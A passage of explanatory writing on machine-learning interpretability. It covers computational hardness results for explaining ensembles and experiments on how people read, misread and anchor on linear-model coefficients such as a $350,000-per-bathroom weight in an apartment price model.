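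A combination of simple models can be hard to explain. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that many questions about explaining a model's decisions become computationally hard when even two linear models vote. A few decision trees are still manageable, but many are not, even if each tree is tiny. Exact Shapley values are fast to calculate for a single tree but hard to calculate for a linear classifier.

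These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to explain. They also measure how much work a computer must do. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. The experiments support this caution. A computer can find the most important input in a tree very quickly, yet many participants in Bell and colleagues' study chose the wrong one.

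### Reading a coefficient and believing it

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bell, Lage and their colleagues did not test whether people could tell a true parameter from a false one. Lage and colleagues used rules about imaginary aliens, which could not be true or false outside the experiment. Bell and colleagues asked which input mattered most to a model, not why pupils fail.

Someone who learned the apartment model's coefficients perfectly could predict its output perfectly and still be badly wrong about the apartment with three bathrooms. The $350,000 is the difference in predicted price between two apartments with the same floor area when one has an extra bathroom. An owner would not necessarily gain that much by adding a bathroom, because apartments with more bathrooms may also be better in other ways.

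The eight-input version had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because that number correlates with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken the negative coefficient for an error. Like the negative weight in the heartbeat example, it can improve predictions without meaning that an extra room lowers the price.

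Seeing a model's coefficients can also influence what people believe about the world. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-input model's coefficients on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and used them to estimate prices.
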